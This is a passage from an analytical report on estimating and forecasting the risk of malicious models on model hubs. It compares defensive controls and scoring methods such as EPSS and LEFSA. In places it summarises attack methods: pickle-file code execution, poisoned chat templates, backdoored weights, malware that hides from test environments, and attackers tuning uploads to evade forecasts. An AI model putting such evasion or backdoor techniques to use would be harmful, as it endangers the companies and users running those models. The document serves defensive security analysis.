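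Murray and colleagues recommend modelling tail risks separately. They expect their method to understate the total when the tail is heavy, because their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss, not how much individual losses vary. For this company, the source of the data matters more than the shape of the curve. Replacing Verizon's claims with Cyentia's records multiplies the mean by ten, though part of that increase comes from the mismatch between public records and the company's rate.

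### What a measurement is worth

The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when the company knows an input before deciding. Even a very uncertain input is not worth measuring if no plausible value would change what the company does.

Suppose the company is considering a rule that costs $2,000 a year and prevents 60% of incidents. On average the rule would avoid losses of about $760 a year, so it is not worth adopting on cost alone. It would be worth adopting if the company learned that more than 71 repositories per million were malicious. Under the company's assumptions, there is an 8% chance that the prevalence is that high, and the saving in those cases is sometimes large. Averaged over all the possibilities, knowing the prevalence exactly would be worth about $180 a year.

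The same calculation gives about $21 a year for P(causes loss) and $4 each for P(passes screening) and P(loaded in a way that triggers it). The last two are worth so little because even if either probability were 100%, the rule's benefit would rise only to about $2,100, barely above its cost.

The company downloads too few repositories to measure prevalence itself. By the rule of three, finding no malicious repositories among 2,000 would only rule out a prevalence above 1,500 per million. Ruling out a prevalence above 71 per million would take about 42,000 clean repositories. Hugging Face could examine that many, and the result would be worth about $1.8 million a year across 10,000 similar companies facing the same decision.

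For a single company, the size of a loss is probably more useful to investigate. If the company thinks there is even a 5% chance that Cyentia's figures describe its losses better than Verizon's, settling the question is worth about $280 a year. Listing the credentials, customer data and payment systems that an attacker could reach from each machine that loads models would help settle it. A few days of staff time would cost more than $280, so the list is worthwhile only if the company can also use it for other security decisions, which it usually can.

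### Three controls compared

The reductions below are judgements and the costs are invented. The loss avoided counts only attacks that run code.

| Control | Factor it changes | Incidents prevented | Cost per year | Loss avoided per year | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only safetensors files | P(loaded in a way that triggers it) | 60% | $2,000 | $760 | $0.38 |
| Load and run models in isolation | P(causes loss) | 80% | $15,000 | $1,020 | $0.07 |
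| Reviewed internal list | Number of repositories taken, and the share malicious | 90% | $40,000 | $1,140 | $0.03 |

None of the controls pays for itself on these figures. But with Cyentia's losses, the safetensors rule would avoid $3.80 of losses per dollar spent, and isolation $0.67. Changing the prevalence or the loss data doesn't affect the ranking, because both scale all three benefits equally. The ranking does depend on the controls' costs. A company that already has isolated machines, for example, might add model loading to them for almost nothing.

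A **safetensors-only rule** would have blocked all 41 malicious models from ModelShield's first scan, because they used pickle, PyTorch, Joblib, NumPy, Dill or scikit-learn files. It would not have stopped the fake Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found, which attacked through a script. The assumed 60% allows for attacks of that kind.

The rule also doesn't stop backdoored weights or chat templates. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026) cites a Spectrum Security warning that poisoned templates also work with safetensors models, because the template is in a separate settings file. Staff could have avoided Mir2k's version of the attack at no cost by never pasting a model's commands into a terminal. For AI agents, 黃 recommends turning off the option to run commands without confirmation.

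An isolated machine, with no credentials or access to the company's network, gives a thief little to steal. Isolating only the first load is not enough. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, 19 of the 41 malicious models did nothing harmful until somebody used them. The malware behind the fake Privacy Filter also checked for virtual machines and other signs of a test environment. A file like that could appear harmless in isolation and run its malicious code after an engineer moves it to a laptop.

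The company could monitor each model while it runs in isolation. ModelShield took an average of 17.8 seconds per model, so 2,000 models would need about ten hours of computing a year. Most of the $15,000 would pay for staff time. Isolation doesn't prevent harm from a backdoored model's answers once the company relies on them.

With a **reviewed list**, staff choose from perhaps 200 repositories that a reviewer has approved. A delay before approval is useful in itself. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI released the genuine Privacy Filter in late April, and the fake was trending by 7 May. A reviewer who waited a month before approving any new repository would probably have avoided it. ModelShield found another malicious model, disguised as a small language model called MiniLM, within an hour of its upload, when it already had 126 downloads.

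The list has to name an exact version of each model, because Mir2k's templates were harmless until the attacker replaced them. A reviewer can read a template but can't see a backdoor in the weights. The list is still the only one of the three controls that reduces exposure to backdoored weights, because staff use fewer models from strangers.

That benefit could outweigh everything in the table. In the earlier example of a company with 20 models in service, backdoored weights cost $90 a year if few attackers published them and $180,000 a year if many did. If this company also has 20 models in service, a 1% chance of the second case adds $1,800 to its expected loss, more than the $1,270 total from attacks that run code. Even so, if the list halved the exposure to backdoors, it would pay for itself only if the company thought the case with many attackers was at least about 43% likely.

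The savings in the table can't be added together because the controls prevent some of the same incidents. If the company adopts the safetensors rule first, 40% of the incidents remain, and isolation then prevents 80% of those. Isolation's benefit therefore falls from $1,020 to about $410 a year. A company that compares each control only with having no controls will overestimate the value of the second one it adopts.

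### One base model, eight teams

The calculation so far treats every incident as separate. Nguyen and colleagues found the flagged sentiment classifier in 449 code repositories and 82 applications, and they call the result correlated risk. The company faces the same risk if all eight teams use copies of one base model.

Suppose each of the eight teams has a one in 4,000 chance a year of a loss from a compromised base model, the rate borrowed earlier from software packages and divided by ten. The teams share one base model, so an attacker who compromises it causes losses of the same size at all eight. An analyst who assumes independence treats each team's loss as a separate event, as if each team had its own base model. The expected number of team losses is 0.002 a year in both cases.

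| Company's loss in one year | Assuming independence | With one shared base model |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 1 in 500 | 1 in 4,000 |
| More than $1 million | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 9,500 |
| More than $10 million | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 41,000 |
| More than $100 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 490,000 |

Assuming independence overstates the chance of any loss by a factor of eight and understates the chance of losing more than $100 million by a factor of three. The two errors nearly cancel at a threshold of around $10 million. The second error is no larger because losses vary so widely that a single team can have a very large loss on its own.

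The error is far worse if a compromise always costs a team the same amount, say $2 million. If compromises were independent, the company would lose more than $10 million only in a year when at least six teams were compromised, which would practically never happen. With a shared base model, the company has a one in 4,000 chance each year of losing $16 million.

To fix the simulation, the analyst first draws, for each simulated year, whether an attacker has compromised each base model, then applies the result to every team that uses that model. Murray and colleagues do the same thing in a Bayesian network by giving the affected steps a common parent. The company's model inventory should show which teams share a base model.

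## Testing whether the estimates are calibrated

The simulation estimated the logistics company's chance of a harmful incident at about 0.17% a year. The company can't check that estimate against its own record, because at that rate it would wait an average of 570 years for one incident. Testing calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and a score that doesn't reward forecasters for always predicting that nothing will happen.

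### Scoring forecasts of rare events

The simplest test is a reliability diagram. An analyst sorts forecasts into groups, such as all those near 1%, and plots the average forecast in each group against the share of those events that happened. The points lie close to the diagonal if the forecasts are well calibrated.

Rare events make the diagram hard to read. Even if 1,000 companies each get a correct forecast of 0.1%, the observed rate could easily be zero or twice the forecast. On axes that run from 0 to 100%, a forecast of 0.1% and a true rate of 1% also look almost identical. Logarithmic axes would separate them but can't show a group with no incidents.

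The Brier score reduces the comparison to one number. If f is the forecast probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If attacks harm one company in 1,000 each year, a forecaster who always says "no attack" gets 0.001, which looks nearly perfect.

Comparison with a base-rate forecast exposes the trick. Someone who gives every company the average rate p gets a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.000999 here. The Brier skill score measures the improvement over that:

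skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / base-rate Brier score)

The "no attack" forecaster has a skill of −0.1%, slightly worse than somebody who knows only the average.

The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better here too. A forecaster who gives 0% to an attack that then happens gets an infinite score. The table compares four forecasters on an invented group of companies. A tenth of the companies have a 5.5% chance of an incident and the rest have 0.5%, so the average is 1%.

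| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Skill | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for every company | 0.01000 | −1.0% | Infinite |
| 2.5% for every company | 0.01013 | −2.3% | 0.062 |
| 1% for every company | 0.00990 | 0% | 0.056 |
| The true probability for each company | 0.00968 | 2.3% | 0.050 |

Even the forecaster who knows every true probability has a skill of only 2.3%, because nobody can know which of the riskier companies will be unlucky. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) notes more generally that perfect forecasts of uncertain events cannot get a Brier score of 0, and that a score of 0 may indicate a serious error.

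The first two rows illustrate an objection Jewson raises in *The problem with the Brier score* (2018). A forecast of 2.5% is too high but sensible, while a forecast of 0% is disastrous for anyone who relies on it, yet the 0% forecast gets the better Brier score. A forecast of 0% beats any constant forecast that is more than twice the true rate. Jewson concludes that forecasters should replace the Brier score with one based on the likelihood, such as the logarithmic score.

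Under either score, a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability, which makes that claim too strong as a general rule. The two scores differ in how they rank forecasts that are wrong. For malicious models, the logarithmic score is the better choice because a company that budgets for a rate of zero makes a worse mistake than one that overestimates the rate by a factor of 2.5. But a single wrongly recorded incident can ruin the score of a forecaster who gave it one chance in a million. *Predicting Failures of Point Forecasts* (2011) describes the common precaution of keeping every forecast slightly away from 0 and 1.

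*GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting, takes the base rate from the same data it uses to score the forecasts. For rare attacks, the analyst should set the base rate before the test. If it comes from the test data and no company has an incident, the base rate is zero, a forecast of zero gets a perfect score, and the skill formula divides by zero.

Forecasters should be judged on all the companies they assessed, not only those that suffered an attack. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that judging them only on the attacked companies would favor a forecaster who predicted disaster for everyone, because the false alarms would not be counted. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) proposes scores that put extra weight on extreme outcomes without creating an incentive to predict disaster for everyone.

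### Backtesting a loss percentile

A loss exceedance curve can also be tested against the size of actual losses. If a company's stated 95th percentile for annual losses is right, its losses should exceed that amount in about 5% of years. A backtest counts the years in which they do. In 100 organisation-years, the analyst would expect five such years, and ten or more would be good evidence that the percentile is too low. But if losses actually exceeded it in 10% of years, the analyst would see ten or more only about 55% of the time.

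The ordinary backtest does not work for the logistics company. The company's 95th and 99th percentile losses are both zero, and losses are so rare that almost no exceedances would appear even if the simulation were badly wrong. The analyst would instead have to test the chance of any loss, and then test the size of losses among companies that had one.

Passing a backtest at one percentile is little evidence that a model is right about larger losses. The lognormal and Pareto curves fitted earlier to Cyentia's figures have the same 95th percentile, $32 million, so a backtest at that percentile would pass both or fail both. But 1% of losses exceed $166 million under the lognormal, compared with 1.9% under the Pareto. Distinguishing these percentages would take about 1,000 recorded losses.

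### How many organisation-years a test needs

Suppose an analyst claims that a company has a 1% chance of an incident each year, and a critic says the chance is 2%. They agree on a test that wrongly rejects the 1% claim at most 5% of the time and, if the critic is right, rejects it at least 80% of the time. How much data do they need?

The number of incidents in n independent organisation-years follows a binomial distribution. The smallest n that works is 905, and the test rejects the 1% claim after 15 or more incidents. If the rate is 1%, the expected number is about nine, and the chance of 15 or more is 4%. If the rate is 2%, the expected number is 18, and that chance is 80%.

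Because incidents come in whole numbers, a slightly larger sample can be less likely to detect the higher rate. With 940 organisation-years, for example, the threshold has to rise to 16, and the chance of detection falls just below 80%. From 1,015 organisation-years onwards, the chance stays above 80%, so "about 1,000" is a fair summary.

The test needs more data as attacks become rarer. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 9,060 organisation-years. Large errors are easier to detect. Distinguishing 0.1% from 1% takes about 300 organisation-years, because two incidents are enough to reject the lower rate. The 90% range for the logistics company's rate spanned a factor of about 280, so even a crude test could rule out part of it.

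All these numbers assume that companies suffer incidents independently. If they fall into groups of m, and any two companies in a group have incidents with correlation ρ, a rough correction is:

effective number = organisation-years / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The table applies it to 1,000 organisation-years, split into ten groups of 100. The organisations in each group share a base model, and each organisation has a 1% chance of an incident.

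| Correlation | Chance that a company is hit, given that another in its group is | Effective organisation-years | Organisation-years the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,000 | 905 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 503 | 1,800 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 92 | 9,900 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 90,500 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in the records, but it halves the value of the data.

### LEFSA: calibration tested on ordinary incidents

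Security forecasts can pass a calibration test when the events are frequent enough. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (Peters and Eian, 2026) describes LEFSA (Loss Event Frequency Security Analyser), a system that estimates the probability that a particular machine will appear in a security incident the following week. The data cover 110,924 machines in 23 organisations over 12 weeks. All the organisations used the same Microsoft security software and the same monitoring company, Mnemonic, whose analysts recorded the incidents. Incidents occurred in about 1,280 of the 952,770 machine-weeks (0.134%).

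The researchers repeatedly trained a model on all the weeks so far and scored its forecasts for the next week. The last column below adds a comparison to help interpret each result.

| Measure | Average | Range across weeks | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.90 | 0.82 to 0.95 | 0.5 for random guessing |
| PR-AUC | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.37 | About 0.001 for random guessing |
| Accuracy | 99.87% | 99.75% to 99.95% | About 99.87% for always saying "no incident" |
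| Expected calibration error | 0.094 points | 0.023 to 0.187 points | About 0.134 points for always saying 0% |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.30 | 1 is ideal |

The ROC-AUC of 0.90 means that a machine with an incident had a higher forecast than a machine without one in 90% of random pairs. PR-AUC is roughly the precision (the share of flagged machines that have an incident), averaged over cut-offs from strict to lenient. The PR-AUC of 0.23 means that, on average, more than three-quarters of flagged machines would be false alarms, which is still far better than chance.

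The accuracy figure adds nothing, since a forecaster who always said "no incident" would match it. The calibration error, which is the average gap between forecast and observed rates, also deserves less praise than Peters and Eian give it, because a gap of 0.094 percentage points is 70% of the average incident rate. The slope is more encouraging. It averaged 1.00, though it was below 1 in some weeks, when the forecasts were too extreme, and above 1 in others, when they were too cautious.

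Adding up the forecasts for single machines did not produce reliable forecasts for groups. The variance in the total number of affected machines was about 37 times what independent incidents would produce. If we use that ratio as the same kind of correction as in the previous table, the 1,280 affected machine-weeks contain about as much information about the overall rate as 34 independent ones. Peters and Eian leave modelling the connections between machines to future work.

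LEFSA could be tested within three months because small incidents are common and every organisation's machines sent the same kind of data to one company. Neither condition holds for malicious models. LEFSA predicted security incidents of any kind, and the researchers did not report separately on those caused by a model. The strongest predictor was whether the machine had been in an incident the week before, which can't help with a company's first malicious model. A backdoor that corrupts a model's answers might never trigger an alert. The researchers also left out the size of losses, so a wiped laptop and a ruinous theft count the same.

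### EPSS: forecasting which software flaws attackers will use

The longest-running public forecasts in this field come from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Every day it estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit each published software flaw in the next 30 days. The security company Empirical Security builds the model, and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the scores. The current version, v5, dates from 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*.

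The outcome data for EPSS v3 combined records from four organisations that run intrusion detectors and decoy machines around the world (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, 2023). Any recorded attempt to exploit a flaw counts, whether or not it succeeds. For v4, released in 2025, the developers added malware and endpoint detections, and they were seeing attempts against about 12,000 flaws a month (Empirical Security, *Introducing EPSS v4*).

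The most informative calibration result is still v3's Brier score of 0.0162 for December 2022, which Jacobs and colleagues reported and called objectively very low. Attackers tried to exploit nearly 8,000 of 192,035 flaws that month, so a forecaster that assigned every flaw the base rate would have scored about 0.040. The v3 score is about 59% lower, which is a strong result and supports the model better than the raw score does.

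The v5 announcement gives a measure of ranking instead. On data from 4 May 2026, v5 scored 0.633 and v4 scored 0.514, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing about 0.025. The outcome data have changed since 2022, so these scores do not show a decline from the 0.779 reported for v3. The developer also says it improved the calibration, but the announcement includes no figure for this.

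Outsiders can check the published EPSS scores but cannot reproduce them, because FIRST does not share the underlying data, model or code (*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, 2025). To test EPSS v4, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ranked 38,368 flaws by their scores 30 days after publication and selected the top 5%. They then checked which flaws the US government added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in the next 180 days. The top 5% by EPSS included 16 of the 40 flaws added, compared with five for the top 5% by CVSS, a severity scale. A random 5% would have included about two.

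The same test on 15,141 flaws from early 2026 had only 11 positive cases, too few to rank EPSS against CVSS. EPSS scores identified three of the 11 and CVSS scores identified four, but the CVSS count could have been anywhere from one to five, depending on how the researchers broke ties between equal scores.

EPSS forecasts exploitation globally, so even a good score does not measure the risk to a particular company. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all exploited flaws never appear in attacks on more than 0.02% of organisations. To estimate its own risk from the global forecast, a company has to know whether it runs the software and whether an attacker can reach it.

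### What an equivalent for model hubs would need

The table sets EPSS beside a possible forecasting system for model repositories. The 90-day period is only an example.

| | EPSS | Model repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A published flaw | One exact version of a repository |
| Question | Will a sensor record an attempt to exploit it within 30 days? | Will reviewers confirm within 90 days that it is malicious? |
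| Outcome data | Intrusion detectors, decoy machines, malware and endpoint detections | Fixed scanners with human review, and reports from users' machines |
| Known positives | About 12,000 flaws a month | 41 models among 105,000 uploads in spring 2026 |

EPSS forecasts whether attackers will exploit a publicly known software flaw. A malicious model is already malicious when its forecast begins, so the forecast would instead predict whether anyone will find out. That depends partly on how carefully reviewers look, and a forecast of "harmless" would be scored as correct for a model whose backdoor nobody discovered.

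The system would therefore need some outcome data that don't depend on the scanners supplying its inputs. Otherwise it could get an excellent score by learning to predict what a scanner flags. The data could come from company machines that report the fingerprint of any model involved in an incident, or from full manual review of a random sample of repositories, including those with no flags. However, at a rate of 41 in 105,000, a sample of 1,000 would contain a malicious model only about a third of the time.

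The organiser must also keep a record of what was known on each date. Empirical Security says that, for a related commercial model, it computes the inputs each midnight, never overwrites old data, and trains only on information available before the forecast period. It also treats "no observed activity" as a limit of its sensors, not as proof that nothing happened. A model hub would have to keep deleted repositories and their earlier versions to maintain a similar record.

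Stored forecasts need a version number as well. On the day v5 replaced v4, the score of one flaw rose from 0.04% to 0.71%, according to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*. An analyst who didn't know about the new version might have mistaken the 18-fold increase for a change in attackers' behavior.

### Partial tests

Until such a system exists, a company can test parts of its estimate, most directly by scoring each factor of the chain separately. If the company forecasts that 30% of malicious files pass its screening, it can plant 100 harmless test files and count how many pass. If the true rate is 30%, the count will usually fall between 21 and 39, which is precise enough to be useful. The company can test another factor in the same way, using records of loading settings.

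Even if every factor passes its test, their product could be wrong because the models that get past screening may be the most harmful, as in the earlier example with crude and skilled attackers. Planted files can't reveal this link between evading screening and causing harm, and they imitate only attacks that the company has thought of.

Forecasts of frequent precursors test knowledge of attackers more directly. Every quarter, forecasters could answer a question like the earlier one about confirmed malicious repositories. FIRST already makes similar forecasts of how many software flaws will be published. SecurityBrief quotes Jerry Gamblin, one of the FIRST forecasters, as saying that the job is now to know which flaws will do damage rather than to count them. Forecasts of malicious uploads have the same limit, because they don't test estimates of how many companies run the models or how much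 those companies lose.

Quarterly forecasts also accumulate slowly. After three years, a forecaster has given 12 ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the answer. Eight or fewer correct ranges would be good evidence of overconfidence, because a well-calibrated forecaster does that badly only about 3% of the time. But this test would miss about half of the forecasters whose ranges contain the answer only 70% of the time.

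Pooled incident reporting is the only one of these tests that measures harm directly. If 1,000 independent companies reported for a year, their reports could show whether the annual incident rate is closer to 1% or 2%. Companies without incidents would have to report too, or nobody could calculate a rate. Each report should name the base model and loading library involved, so that analysts can count a shared cause once. In LEFSA, models trained on data from all 23 organisations generally did better than models trained on data from one, which is some encouragement for pooling.

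Pooling can't correct for incidents that nobody notices. However many companies report, a true rate of 2% with half the incidents missed looks the same as a true rate of 1% with none missed. A pool would also need far longer to test estimates of the largest losses, and for backdoored weights it might record nothing for years, whether attacks were absent or undetected.

### When attackers react to the forecasts

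Unlike the weather, attackers can respond to forecasts. Jacobs and colleagues consider whether attackers might turn to flaws with low EPSS scores once defenders stop fixing them, or plant false signals on sites that supply the model's data. In 2023 they knew of no evidence that either had happened. The concern is stronger for model hubs, where an attacker can create a new repository in minutes and adjust it until its forecast risk is low.

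Defenders also react to forecasts. If a forecast leads companies to block a model, the harm doesn't happen, and a correct warning looks like a false alarm. EPSS largely avoids this problem because its forecasts are scored against attempted attacks, whether or not they succeed. Forecasts for model hubs could similarly be scored against confirmed malicious uploads and attempted downloads, which companies can still count after blocking the model.

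Neither reaction prevents anyone from scoring the forecasts. A 30-day forecast has a fixed date, and its outcome is known a month later. If attackers have learned to get around it, the scores will get worse. For software flaws, Empirical Security says v3's accuracy slipped only slightly in two years, though it does not say whether attackers' behaviour was the cause.

The reply holds only for the period the forecast covers. Twelve good monthly forecasts show that a forecasting model can keep up with attackers when its developers update it every day. A company that chooses a base model for three years can't update its choice as easily. A test of three-year forecasts would take three years to produce its first results, and attackers may have changed methods by then.
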